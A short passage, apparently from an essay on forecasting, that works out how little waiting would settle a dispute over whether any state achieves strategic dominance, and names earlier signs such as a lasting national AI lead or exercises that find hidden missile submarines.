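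Waiting would do little to show who was right about dominance. If no state achieves it by the agreed date, that outcome was only about 1.08 times as likely under the sceptic's forecast of 0.02% as under the believer's 7.5%. If a state does achieve it, that outcome was 375 times as likely under the believer's forecast, but by then the forecast is no longer useful. Earlier events would be more informative, such as whether a country keeps a large lead in AI for several years or whether exercises repeatedly find hidden missile submarines, though governments would probably keep the exercise results secret.
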